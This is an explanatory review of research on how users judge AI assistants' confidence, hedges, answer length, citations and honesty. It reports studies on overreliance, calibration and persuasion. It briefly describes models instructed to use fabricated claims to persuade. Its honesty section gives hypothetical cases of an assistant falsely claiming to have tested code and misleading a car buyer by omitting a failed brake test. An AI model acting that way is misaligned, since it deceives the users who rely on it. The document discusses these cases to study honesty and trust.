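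*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested the same idea with advice. The 184 participants estimated strangers' weights from photographs, with help from a fictional adviser. Some advisers stated about 95% confidence and others about 30%. In the first five rounds, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. The table shows how credible they found each adviser.

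| Adviser's record | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Always wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence helped the accurate advisers slightly and hurt the inaccurate ones more. It had no detectable effect on how far people moved their own estimates towards the advice. That shift depended mainly on whether the adviser had been right.

### Why one chat reveals so little

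These participants learned the correct answer immediately and for free, which assistant users rarely do. In a second experiment, with 377 people, Sah and colleagues gave some participants the same feedback and others none. Without feedback, people moved an average of 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's. The adviser's accuracy made no detectable difference to how far they moved.

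A third group could give up a ticket for a prize draw to get feedback. Among those with an unconfident adviser, 53% did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. People were therefore less likely to discover a confident adviser's mistakes.

Most chats with an assistant resemble the experiments without feedback or with costly feedback. If an assistant is wrong about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, the user may never find out, or may find out only after forgetting how sure it sounded. Even one discovered error is weak evidence about calibration, since an assistant that is right 95% of the time when it sounds certain will still be wrong in one out of 20 of those answers.

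Conversation doesn't make up for the missing feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the participants who learned to tell a helpful assistant, which argued for right answers, from an unhelpful one, which argued for wrong answers, saw the correct answer after each conversation. Among participants who got no such feedback, the helpful assistant was persuasive 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and the paper treats the two as equally persuasive. These participants could question the assistant and weigh its arguments for several minutes at a time, but this didn't help them work out which kind they had.

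### Hedges in medical answers

A hedge might make users more careful when they can't check an assistant's record. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested this with 404 Americans, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half the answers were wrong. The first group saw no hedges. For the second, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". The third saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI. Everyone could use any other source.

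| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | |
| Desire to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
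| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Correct overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

(The fourth group never saw the AI's answers, so its 58.4% shows how often people would have reached the same answer anyway.)

First-person hedges made people less inclined to follow the AI and more likely to be right. They became more accurate because of the questions the AI got wrong. People also became less keen to use the AI, and one complained that it was "very non-committal", but the hedges did not detectably change how trustworthy they thought it was. A developer who looked only at how much people wanted to use the AI might remove the hedges, even though they made people more accurate.

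The hedges improved people's accuracy even though Kim and colleagues had placed them at random, so the AI was as likely to be right when it hedged as when it didn't. The hedges seem to have prompted people to check the answers. People said they had used their own internet search for 34% of the answers with first-person hedges, compared with 23% of the unhedged answers in the same group. Because the AI was wrong half the time, more checking was bound to improve accuracy. People with no AI were the most accurate, and they used an internet search for 93% of their answers.

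Kim and colleagues emphasise that first-person hedges worked better than impersonal ones, but the evidence for this is thin. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction that were too small to be statistically significant, and the two kinds differed significantly only in people's desire to use the AI. If we look only at the hedged answers, impersonal hedges actually lowered agreement more, by about 14 percentage points compared with unhedged answers in the same group, against 6 for first-person hedges.

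First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" may instead have made people more cautious about the AI in general. When the AI gave a wrong answer without hedging, 44% of people in the first-person group still got the question right, against 33% in the groups that saw no hedges or impersonal ones such as "it's not clear." Participants' explanations fit this idea. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the hedging to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often thought that the question was hard or the evidence conflicting.

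Based on this experiment, Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of advice for designers, recommends first-person hedges. But it warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and need testing with real users.

### Which phrases people rely on

People treat plain statements as confident, even though they contain no confidence marker. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) invited people to play a trivia game with an AI agent called Marvin. Players saw a question about an obscure capital city and the first words of Marvin's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", but not the answer. They then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They relied on both confident and plain openings nearly 90% of the time, and on hedged ones about 10% of the time.

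An assistant that never mentions its confidence therefore seems sure of everything. A hedge has less effect in normal use than the contrast between 90% and 10% suggests, because these players had no other information to judge by. In the medical experiment, where people saw a full answer with links, a hedge changed agreement by at most 14 points.

In further games, players saw Marvin's whole answer and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had chosen well. When Marvin's answers sounded confident only if they were right and hedged only if they were wrong, players soon learned to use this and chose well 97% of the time. For a second group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and was perfectly calibrated afterwards. These players chose well in 76% of the early rounds and only 86% of the later ones. For a third group, Marvin hedged on five correct answers early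 on. These players chose well in 66% of the early rounds, but in 98% of rounds once the unnecessary hedges stopped.

Overconfidence thus seemed to do more lasting harm than excessive hedging. However, each game had only 25 players. Zhou and colleagues also dropped the worst-performing fifth to exclude people who weren't trying, so the remaining players probably learned better than most users would.

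The same phrase can also have different effects in different settings. In *REL-A.I.*, the same team (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) ran three more trivia experiments with 50 people each, varying the agent's greetings, its usual level of confidence and the subject. In one experiment, players met two agents that both used moderately confident phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's". Players relied on these phrases 57% of the time when the agent's other answers were hedged, and 52% when they were highly confident. People seem to judge "pretty sure" against what the speaker usually says. Users of an assistant that hedges constantly may therefore discount its hedges and treat a mild "I think" as an endorsement.

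Players also relied on such phrases more in mathematics (59%) than in law (50%), perhaps because they expect computers to be good at calculation. Greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" made the agent seem much warmer but raised reliance by less than 2% on average. The paper's abstract reports 30% more reliance on agents that people saw as more competent. That figure compares players who had different opinions of the greeting agent, so it doesn't show that greetings caused the difference.

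### Labels, percentages and warnings

Designers can display confidence outside the text of an answer, for instance as a label or a percentage. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, compared several such displays in an experiment with 5,151 people. Each person rated a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, then rated it again after learning whether it was correct. Displays of confidence and of sources had small effects on the first ratings and none on the second. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever display they saw.

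This differs from the witness experiments, where an error did more damage to the confident speaker. It also differs from how people expect to react. When Warren and colleagues asked eight AI users in interviews about a confident answer that proved wrong, one said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." An answer marked as low-confidence that turned out to be right bothered people much less. Perhaps a single answer from an unfamiliar chatbot is too little for people to judge its calibration, or perhaps a label under the text seems less like a personal claim than a witness's "I'm sure".

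The people interviewed disagreed about what confidence percentages meant, even though numbers look more precise than words. Some took "85% confidence" as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between meanings during the interview. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. In the same team's survey of 1,000 American users, most verified answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking elsewhere or inspecting sources rather than by consulting the AI's stated confidence.

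General warnings are even less useful. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who saw information about the risks of using language models for health questions trusted the models less on every part of the trust scale. Their confidence in deciding when to use a model stayed high, with no detectable change. Lower trust would help if people had trusted the models too much, but a warning that covers every answer doesn't help them tell which ones to doubt.

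### Does confidence track accuracy?

Researchers placed the hedges in the experiments described so far, but real assistants place their own, and in 2023 they did it badly. Zhou and colleagues evaluated nine models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2, on 284 multiple-choice questions from a test covering 57 subjects. With no special instructions, at most 5% of answers contained any marker of confidence or doubt. When the researchers used a range of prompts to ask for such markers, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt.

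Answers that expressed certainty were wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for those that expressed doubt, so the markers carried some information. Calculated from these averages, the correlation between sounding certain and being right is roughly 0.2 among the marked answers, well below the 0.49 for the selective assistant in the earlier example of 100 questions. For users, the high error rate among answers that sounded certain mattered more than the correlation, because people accept such answers nearly every time.

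Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to human raters. In several public collections of preference data, hedges appeared in 5.0% of the responses that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. Raters also slightly preferred plain statements to emphatic ones. A reward model, which learns from such data to score responses during training, had the same biases, but much stronger. For questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and hedged phrases −1.86. Raters may have had good reason to reject some hedged responses, which could have been wrong or vague more often, but a model that learns to avoid hedges in general will also avoid the useful ones.

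*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that models were overconfident in all five languages tested (English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin). The models hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the risk of overreliance was high in every language.

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with GPT-5-generation models. They collected thousands of hedged sentences, asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how confident each one sounded, and trained a small program to predict these ratings. They could then compare how confident a model's answers sounded with whether the answers were right.

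One of their measures, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Refusals to answer count as zero confidence. The table shows the results on two sets of factual questions, first with the bare question and then with an added instruction to hedge when unsure.

| Model | SimpleQA (very hard questions) | NQ-Open (easier questions) |
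|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76, then 0.81 | 0.54, then 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47, then 0.56 | 0.63, then 0.68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51, then 0.70 | 0.53, then 0.62 |

Without the instruction, most of these models' wording was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The instruction helped in every case, so the models could hedge more informatively than they did by default, but they were still overconfident. On the hardest questions, GPT-5-mini's expressed confidence and its accuracy differed by an average of 48 percentage points without the instruction and 34 with it.

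### Guessing and declining

By late 2026, newer models had replaced all of these. Leading models now answer many more questions correctly, but they still differ greatly in what they do when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and measures how often each one gives a wrong answer when it could have declined, which it calls the hallucination rate. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

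These rates leave out every question that the model gets right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly. The first guesses on 59% of the other 40, so it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 times. The second guesses on 4% of them, so it gives about 2 wrong answers and declines 38 times. When they give an answer, the first model is right 72% of the time and the second 97%.

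A more accurate model can guess on a larger share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly and still give fewer wrong answers. A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gives about 3 wrong answers. A model that answers 60 correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest gives more than 4. Users would need to know both accuracy and guessing rate to compare two assistants.

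Users can't tell from an assistant's tone whether an answer is a guess or a known fact, because both can appear in the same plain sentence, which people read as confident. The only visible difference between two assistants is that one says "I don't know" more often. Someone who asks both the same hard question may get an answer from the first and an "I don't know" from the second, and conclude that the first knows more. They would have to look up the answer to find out that the first had guessed. The rate at which a model guesses also doesn't show how well its hedges indicate which of its answers are reliable. Even a model that declines when it should may word its other answers in a way that gives no sign of how likely they are to be right.

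### Training a model to hedge usefully

Developers can train models to hedge more informatively by scoring each answer on its effect on a listener. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) did this in *LACIE*, short for listener-aware fine-tuning. A speaker model writes several answers to a trivia question, some of which sound surer than others. A second model plays the listener and accepts or rejects each answer. A program then checks the answers against the known solution. It marks an answer as good if it was right and the listener accepted it, or if it was wrong and the listener rejected it. It marks the rest as bad. The speaker then trains on pairs of good and bad answers and learns to favour the good kind.

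When real people then judged the answers, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model than from the original, and about as many right ones. Useful hedging should have both effects, but 47% is a relative reduction, and people still accepted many errors. The trained model hedged more and declined more often when it was likely to be wrong. When it was right, it tended to sound authoritative or add details. These cues are therefore a better guide to accuracy for that model, but users can't know which assistants were trained this way, and any model can add details to a false answer.

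*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses longer texts, where one paragraph may contain several claims of varying reliability. First, a model writes about the same topic several times. Claims it is unsure of tend to vary between versions. Another model then merges the versions into one text that states how confident to be in each claim, so a claim found in only three of ten versions might be introduced with "I estimate a 30% chance that". The first model learns this style by imitating the merged texts.

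Imitation alone isn't enough, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every version. In the second stage, a simulated reader uses the text to answer related questions with probabilities, and the model earns a reward that depends on the probability given to the correct answer. In a simplified case with two possible answers, suppose a claim of this kind is true with probability q and the text leads the reader to believe it with probability p. The average reward is then

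q × log(p) + (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

The average score is highest when readers' confidence in a claim matches how often claims of that kind are true. If such claims are true 70% of the time, text that leads readers to 70% confidence scores an average of −0.61, using natural logarithms. Text that leads them to 99% scores −1.39, because false claims made with high confidence are penalized heavily, and vague text that leaves them at 50% scores −0.69. The model therefore gains nothing by overstating its confidence or hedging on everything.

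Band and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2, a small model from 2023. In tests, simulated and human readers gave better-calibrated answers after reading its texts than after reading those of similar models trained only to be factual, with comparable accuracy. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies, which weren't part of its training. Both methods reward the effect on the listener, whether or not a hedge reflects the model's internal confidence.

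### Can an assistant hedge too much?

If every hedge makes people doubt an answer, an assistant that hedges on right answers may lead people to rely on it too little. The clearest test is in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), which compared two ways of placing hedges. In one, the researchers knew which of the assistant's turns were wrong and hedged exactly those. People's acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of the right ones barely changed.

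In the second version, the assistant chose which turns to hedge using a measure of its own uncertainty. About 69% of the hedged turns were wrong, far better than chance. Users' acceptance of those errors fell from 57% to 41%, but their acceptance of correct turns that were hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. They also accepted unhedged errors slightly more than before. None of the differences in this version was statistically significant, so their size is uncertain, but they suggest that hedges that are right two times out of three can hurt users about as much as they help.

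The medical experiment is more reassuring. When the AI was right, people who saw impersonal hedges answered correctly 83% of the time if it hedged and 95% of the time if it didn't. Yet across all the questions the AI got right, they did as well as people who saw no hedges, because the hedges shifted their trust toward the unhedged answers without lowering it overall. But that AI was wrong half the time. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, almost all hedges placed at random would fall on correct answers.

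How much hedging is too much depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a mistake is five times as bad for a user as having to check an answer, and checking always reveals the truth, then checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above one in five. Hedges help this user if hedged answers are wrong more often than that and unhedged answers are wrong less often. If an assistant hedges so often that only a tenth of its hedged answers are wrong, the user should ignore the hedges. A mistake about a drug dose could be a thousand times as bad as having to check, so the user should check even the confident answers.

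The objection is therefore a good argument against hedging on everything, but not against hedging selectively. Developers also have a commercial reason to worry about hedges. In the REL-A.I. experiments, 74% of players were willing to work again with the agent that usually sounded confident, compared with 40% for the one that usually hedged. Players also rated the confident agent as more competent, though they had never seen either agent's answers.

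## Length, detail and citations

Suppose someone asks an assistant how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. It could reply "About six minutes." A fuller reply could differ in four ways that people often confuse. It could use more words, perhaps by restating the question and wishing the user a good breakfast. It could give more specific information, as in "Six minutes for a large egg from the fridge, longer in the mountains," which is still short. It could add headings, bullet points and bold type, or it could cite a source. These features can vary separately, so a page of neatly formatted text may contain only one fact.

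When a person writes an answer, its length, detail, layout and references are some evidence of effort or knowledge. Writing at length takes time, exact figures usually have to come from somewhere, a tidy layout suggests care, and a reference suggests that the writer has read something. A language model can produce all four in seconds, whether or not the answer is right, and it can cite sources that don't exist. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) describes the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a court penalised lawyers for submitting legal decisions that an AI system had invented.

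Citations have one advantage over the other three features because a reader can open the source and look for the claim, but their usefulness depends on whether readers do this.

### Two gaps between models and their users

The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers carry information about whether its answer is right, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information users miss. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

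The researchers compared people's estimates with the models' internal probabilities in two ways. One was the calibration gap, which is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's. Calibration error is how far the estimated probabilities are from the share of answers that are right. Suppose a model gives ten answers a 90% probability of being right and another ten a 50% probability. If nine of the first ten and five of the second ten are right, its calibration error is zero. If a user finds all 20 explanations equally convincing and gives each answer an 85% chance of being right, the user's calibration error is 15 percentage points, because only 14 of the 20 (70%) are right. The calibration gap is therefore also 15 points.

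The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model and the user separate right answers from wrong ones, measured by the AUROC from the section on hedging (given here as a percentage). For the same 20 answers, the model scores about 74%. The user gave every answer 85% and so scores 50%, no better than guessing. The gap is therefore 24 points. This user could close the calibration gap by saying 70% every time, but would still not know which answers to doubt.

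The table shows the results for the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: users | Right answer ranked above wrong: model | Right answer ranked above wrong: users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 78% | 59% |

The discrimination gap was large for all three models. The calibration gap was much smaller for GPT-4o, partly because its probabilities were too low, while users' estimates were more often too high.

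The choice of questions probably made users look more overconfident than they would be in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues wanted questions from across the range of the models' confidence, so they included many hard ones. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from. A user who expected about 85% accuracy would have been overconfident in the experiment but not with the larger sample. The choice of questions doesn't explain why users were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

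### Longer explanations of the same answers

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed another 179 people long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words), or just a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." The answers were the same whatever the length, so a longer explanation did not mean the answer was more likely to be right.

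People still gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statements. In the lens model's terms, length was a cue that people used although it had no validity. A long explanation offers more reasoning to check, but most participants didn't know enough about the subjects to find the flaws.

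The experiment also varied how sure the explanations sounded, and this affected people's estimates too. When the researchers analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's discrimination scores were between 65% and 69%. These scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same data to set the cutoffs for low, medium and high probability. On the multiple-choice questions, people could tell that an answer was doubtful, but matched wording didn't help them choose the right one.

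Length doesn't always have an effect. In the flood-barrier experiment, Yazan and colleagues found no link between the length of the assistant's answers and how much confidence people lost in the experts. But the answers varied little in length, and those with personal references were only 21 words longer on average.

### More claims, more persuasion

Longer answers may also contain more facts, or more claims that look like facts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on political issues with 76,977 UK adults, most of whom talked with language models prompted to change their minds. The models received one of eight instructions at random, such as to tell stories, to appeal to moral values, or to supply facts and evidence. The instruction to supply facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point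 scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation went with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The most persuasive models also became less accurate when they supplied more facts. When instructed to do so, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. At 25 and 10 claims, a user would read about 15 accurate claims instead of 8, but also 9 or 10 inaccurate ones instead of 2.

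People responded to the quantity of information, and its accuracy seems to have made little difference. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims added persuasive power after accounting for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making so many claims.

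*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) similarly reports that AI was more persuasive than expert human persuaders, but lost that advantage when researchers limited how much it could write. Human persuaders who made more checkable claims were also more persuasive. This means people respond to the number of claims whether a human or an AI makes them, and an AI can make many more in the same time.

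Both studies measured changes of opinion, not trust. The models also had instructions to persuade, unlike an assistant answering an ordinary question, so the assistant's accuracy might not fall as steeply when a user asks for more detail.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effects of explanations and sources separately. Each of 308 Americans answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some of its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

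| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with the bare answer more often when it was wrong because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone were more useful, raising agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. But when an explanation accompanied the sources, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw only the answer. A satisfying explanation may give people less reason to open the links.

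The best format may depend on how accurate the assistant is. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate assistant, sources alone would lead to the most correct answers only if the assistant was right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, sources with an explanation would do better, because the gain from accepting more right answers would outweigh the harm from accepting more wrong ones. Leading assistants are now right far more often than that on most everyday questions, so explanations may help their users on average.

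Contradictions also reduced overreliance. Theta's explanation for one wrong answer included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Kim and colleagues found that people agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. However, the contradictions occurred by chance in explanations for three of the 12 questions, and those three may have differed from the others in other ways.

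Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked found the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which made checking them more useful than it would be with an assistant whose links are broken or irrelevant.

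### Citations that few readers open

Citations can raise trust even when they have nothing to do with the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated how much they trusted the replies, which had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were links taken at random from other people's questions.

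Participants trusted replies more when they had citations, even random ones, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one. Participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over it, but they did this for fewer than 10% of the replies with citations. They had less trust in the replies they checked. They may have checked because they already doubted the reply, or what they found may have made them doubt it.

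*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 12,000 votes between pairs of answers from models with web search. People tended to prefer answers with more citations. They also tended to prefer longer answers, though less so for simple factual questions. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. In their statistical model of the votes, the number of irrelevant citations was linked with winning almost as strongly as the number of supporting citations (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear link with the votes.

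An irrelevant citation often points to a page on the right topic that doesn't contain the claim, so it looks convincing to anyone who doesn't open it. But this analysis can't show that irrelevant citations won votes, because answers with more citations may also cover more ground, and voters may have preferred them for that reason. The votes also measure preference rather than trust.

People tended to prefer answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and to reject those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia did worse because long encyclopedia articles often don't address the specific question and can be out of date. In one example, a user asking about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet with more recent information.

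Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked people which of two answers they found more trustworthy when one was objectively better. Many chose the worse answer if it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Showing sources raised trust on factual and technical questions, but people largely ignored them on subjective ones.

Many answers mention a source without telling the reader where to find it. An assistant might write "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday" without including a link. Biswas and Lin studied 368,644 exchanges from real conversations in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. The assistant's message referred to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of them but contained a web address in only 1.33%. The saved conversations may omit some links that users saw on screen, so the true gap is probably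 smaller.

Users were somewhat more likely to question or dispute answers that contained these references to authority. That may be because assistants mention authorities more often on subjects people argue about.

### When length is informative

Some correct answers have to be long. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may need to know about doses, exceptions and warning signs, so "usually" would be a poor answer even if true. In such cases, a user who prefers the fuller answer has good reason to. Longer replies also contained slightly fewer errors in the experiment that trained five models to be warmer.

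But a longer answer is also more likely to contain a mistake, even if each of its claims is just as reliable. Suppose each claim an assistant makes has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. An answer with two claims would be entirely correct 90% of the time, while an answer with 20 claims would be entirely correct only 36% of the time.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared 50 concise and 50 verbose answers that a model wrote from retrieved documents. Another model scored them for faithfulness, meaning how well the documents supported their claims. The verbose answers scored lower, but they scored higher once the researchers adjusted for length. Length was strongly linked to lower scores on one set of questions (a correlation of −0.56) and more weakly on two others (about −0.25), where the link could have been due to chance.

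Whether the extra mistakes matter depends on how the user will use the answer. Getting a general's rank wrong in the fifth paragraph hardly affects someone who wants only the year of a battle, but someone following 20 steps to repair a boiler needs every step to be right.

### What a user can check

Users have to open a citation to see whether it supports the claim. An article about rising rents doesn't support "rents rose by 8% last year" unless it gives that figure for the same place and period. Few people will check every claim in a long answer, so it makes sense to start with the one the user's decision depends on.

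Software can make checking easier, though that may not change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in answers about academic papers. The 26 participants trusted the language model less when they used this interface, but their reliance on the model did not clearly change. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI answers about documents with different kinds of help. Those who got supporting information from a language model trusted the separate AI that wrote the answers more than the other groups did, and accepted more of its answers. This kind of help can therefore increase people's trust in an answer instead of encouraging them to question it.

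A website isn't always a better second source than another AI tool. In the six-question experiment by Yazan and colleagues, consulting another AI tool predicted more accurate answers, while searching the web did not. Participants chose where to look, so the difference may reflect who they were or how well they searched.

Some checks need no outside source. A reader can look for contradictions, as in the answer about Brazil, where dividing one population by the other gives about half. A reader can also compare a recommendation with what they asked for. However, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people do this less when an assistant has first asked about their preferences.

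In that experiment, 180 people each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with advice from an assistant. For half of the people, the assistant asked two questions before each recommendation and followed their answers. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement in the written brief. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend a lock that suited their answer but would take two weeks to arrive, when the brief allowed only one week.

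People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the flawed recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% among those who hadn't. They also accepted 76% of the sound ones, against 61%, and spent an average of 55 seconds reading, against 81. Length can't explain the difference, because every recommendation was about 200 words long. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, since the recommendations suited these people's preferences better. But they were also more likely to miss or tolerate a flaw in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of those recommendations, compared with 43% when the flaw was elsewhere.

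The trust questionnaire showed no clear difference between the two groups, although people who had answered questions felt better understood. When Zheng and colleagues asked them directly, most agreed that the questions had made them trust the final recommendation more. They could find any of the flaws just by comparing the recommendation with the brief, which was on the screen beside it.

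## Sounding honest and being honest

A user who finds an error in an assistant's answer doesn't know whether the assistant was mistaken or dishonest. An assistant is honest when it says what it takes to be true and doesn't create false impressions. It is accurate when what it says is true, and well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Frankness is only a tone, and an assistant can write "I'll be blunt with you" before a true statement or a false one.

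### Four cases

An assistant can be confident, sincere and wrong. Suppose it tells someone that the town library closes at six. It learned that time from its training data and gives the same answer however people phrase the question, but the library now closes at five. The answer is honest, though a person who arrives at half past five will find the library closed. If many of the assistant's confident answers are out of date, it is still honest but also badly calibrated.

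An assistant that hedges on something it reliably knows sounds modest but gives a false impression of doubt. For example, it may write that water "might" boil at about 100°C at sea level, "though I can't be certain", when it gives the same correct figure every time anyone asks. That hedge does little harm, but a similar one could do a lot if a user asked whether some symptoms need an ambulance.

Bluntness can also mislead. An assistant that says "Frankly, this code is a mess. I tested it and it crashes" is being dishonest if it never ran the code, even if the code does crash. The harshness may make the claim more believable, since people tend to associate dishonesty with flattery.

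Dishonesty is hardest to spot when every statement is true. Suppose someone who badly wants a used car pastes in the seller's description. The assistant praises the low mileage and fair price but leaves out the failed brake test mentioned further down. The buyer now believes the car is in good condition, though the assistant had reason to think otherwise. An omission is dishonest only if it misleads, so the assistant can leave out the colour of the seats. The participants who called affirming assistants "honest" may have encountered a similar omission, because those assistants' replies tended to leave out the other person's side.

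### What a language model "takes to be true"

To apply this definition to a language model, researchers need a way to find out what the model takes to be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to lie, provided its answers to related questions are consistent. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will say so when asked, and will also give directions to Paris when a traveller asks how to get to the capital. Ren and colleagues leave open whether this is belief in the human sense.

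Researchers can measure a model's confidence in an answer by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. If 17 of 20 answers give one date and three give another, the model's confidence in the first date is 85%. Researchers can also read the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers, as Steyvers and colleagues did for multiple-choice questions. This takes less computation, but companies often keep these probabilities private, and a longer answer can be worded in so many ways that the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of the model's confidence in the answer.

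If training had taught a model to give the same false answer in every context, all three methods would record it as a sincere belief. They work best when something specific, such as a user's opinion or an employer's instruction, makes the model depart from what it says elsewhere.

### Do hedges match the model's own confidence?

Most research on hedging asks whether hedged answers are wrong more often. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, asked instead whether a model's wording matches its own confidence. For each answer, they calculated

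faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

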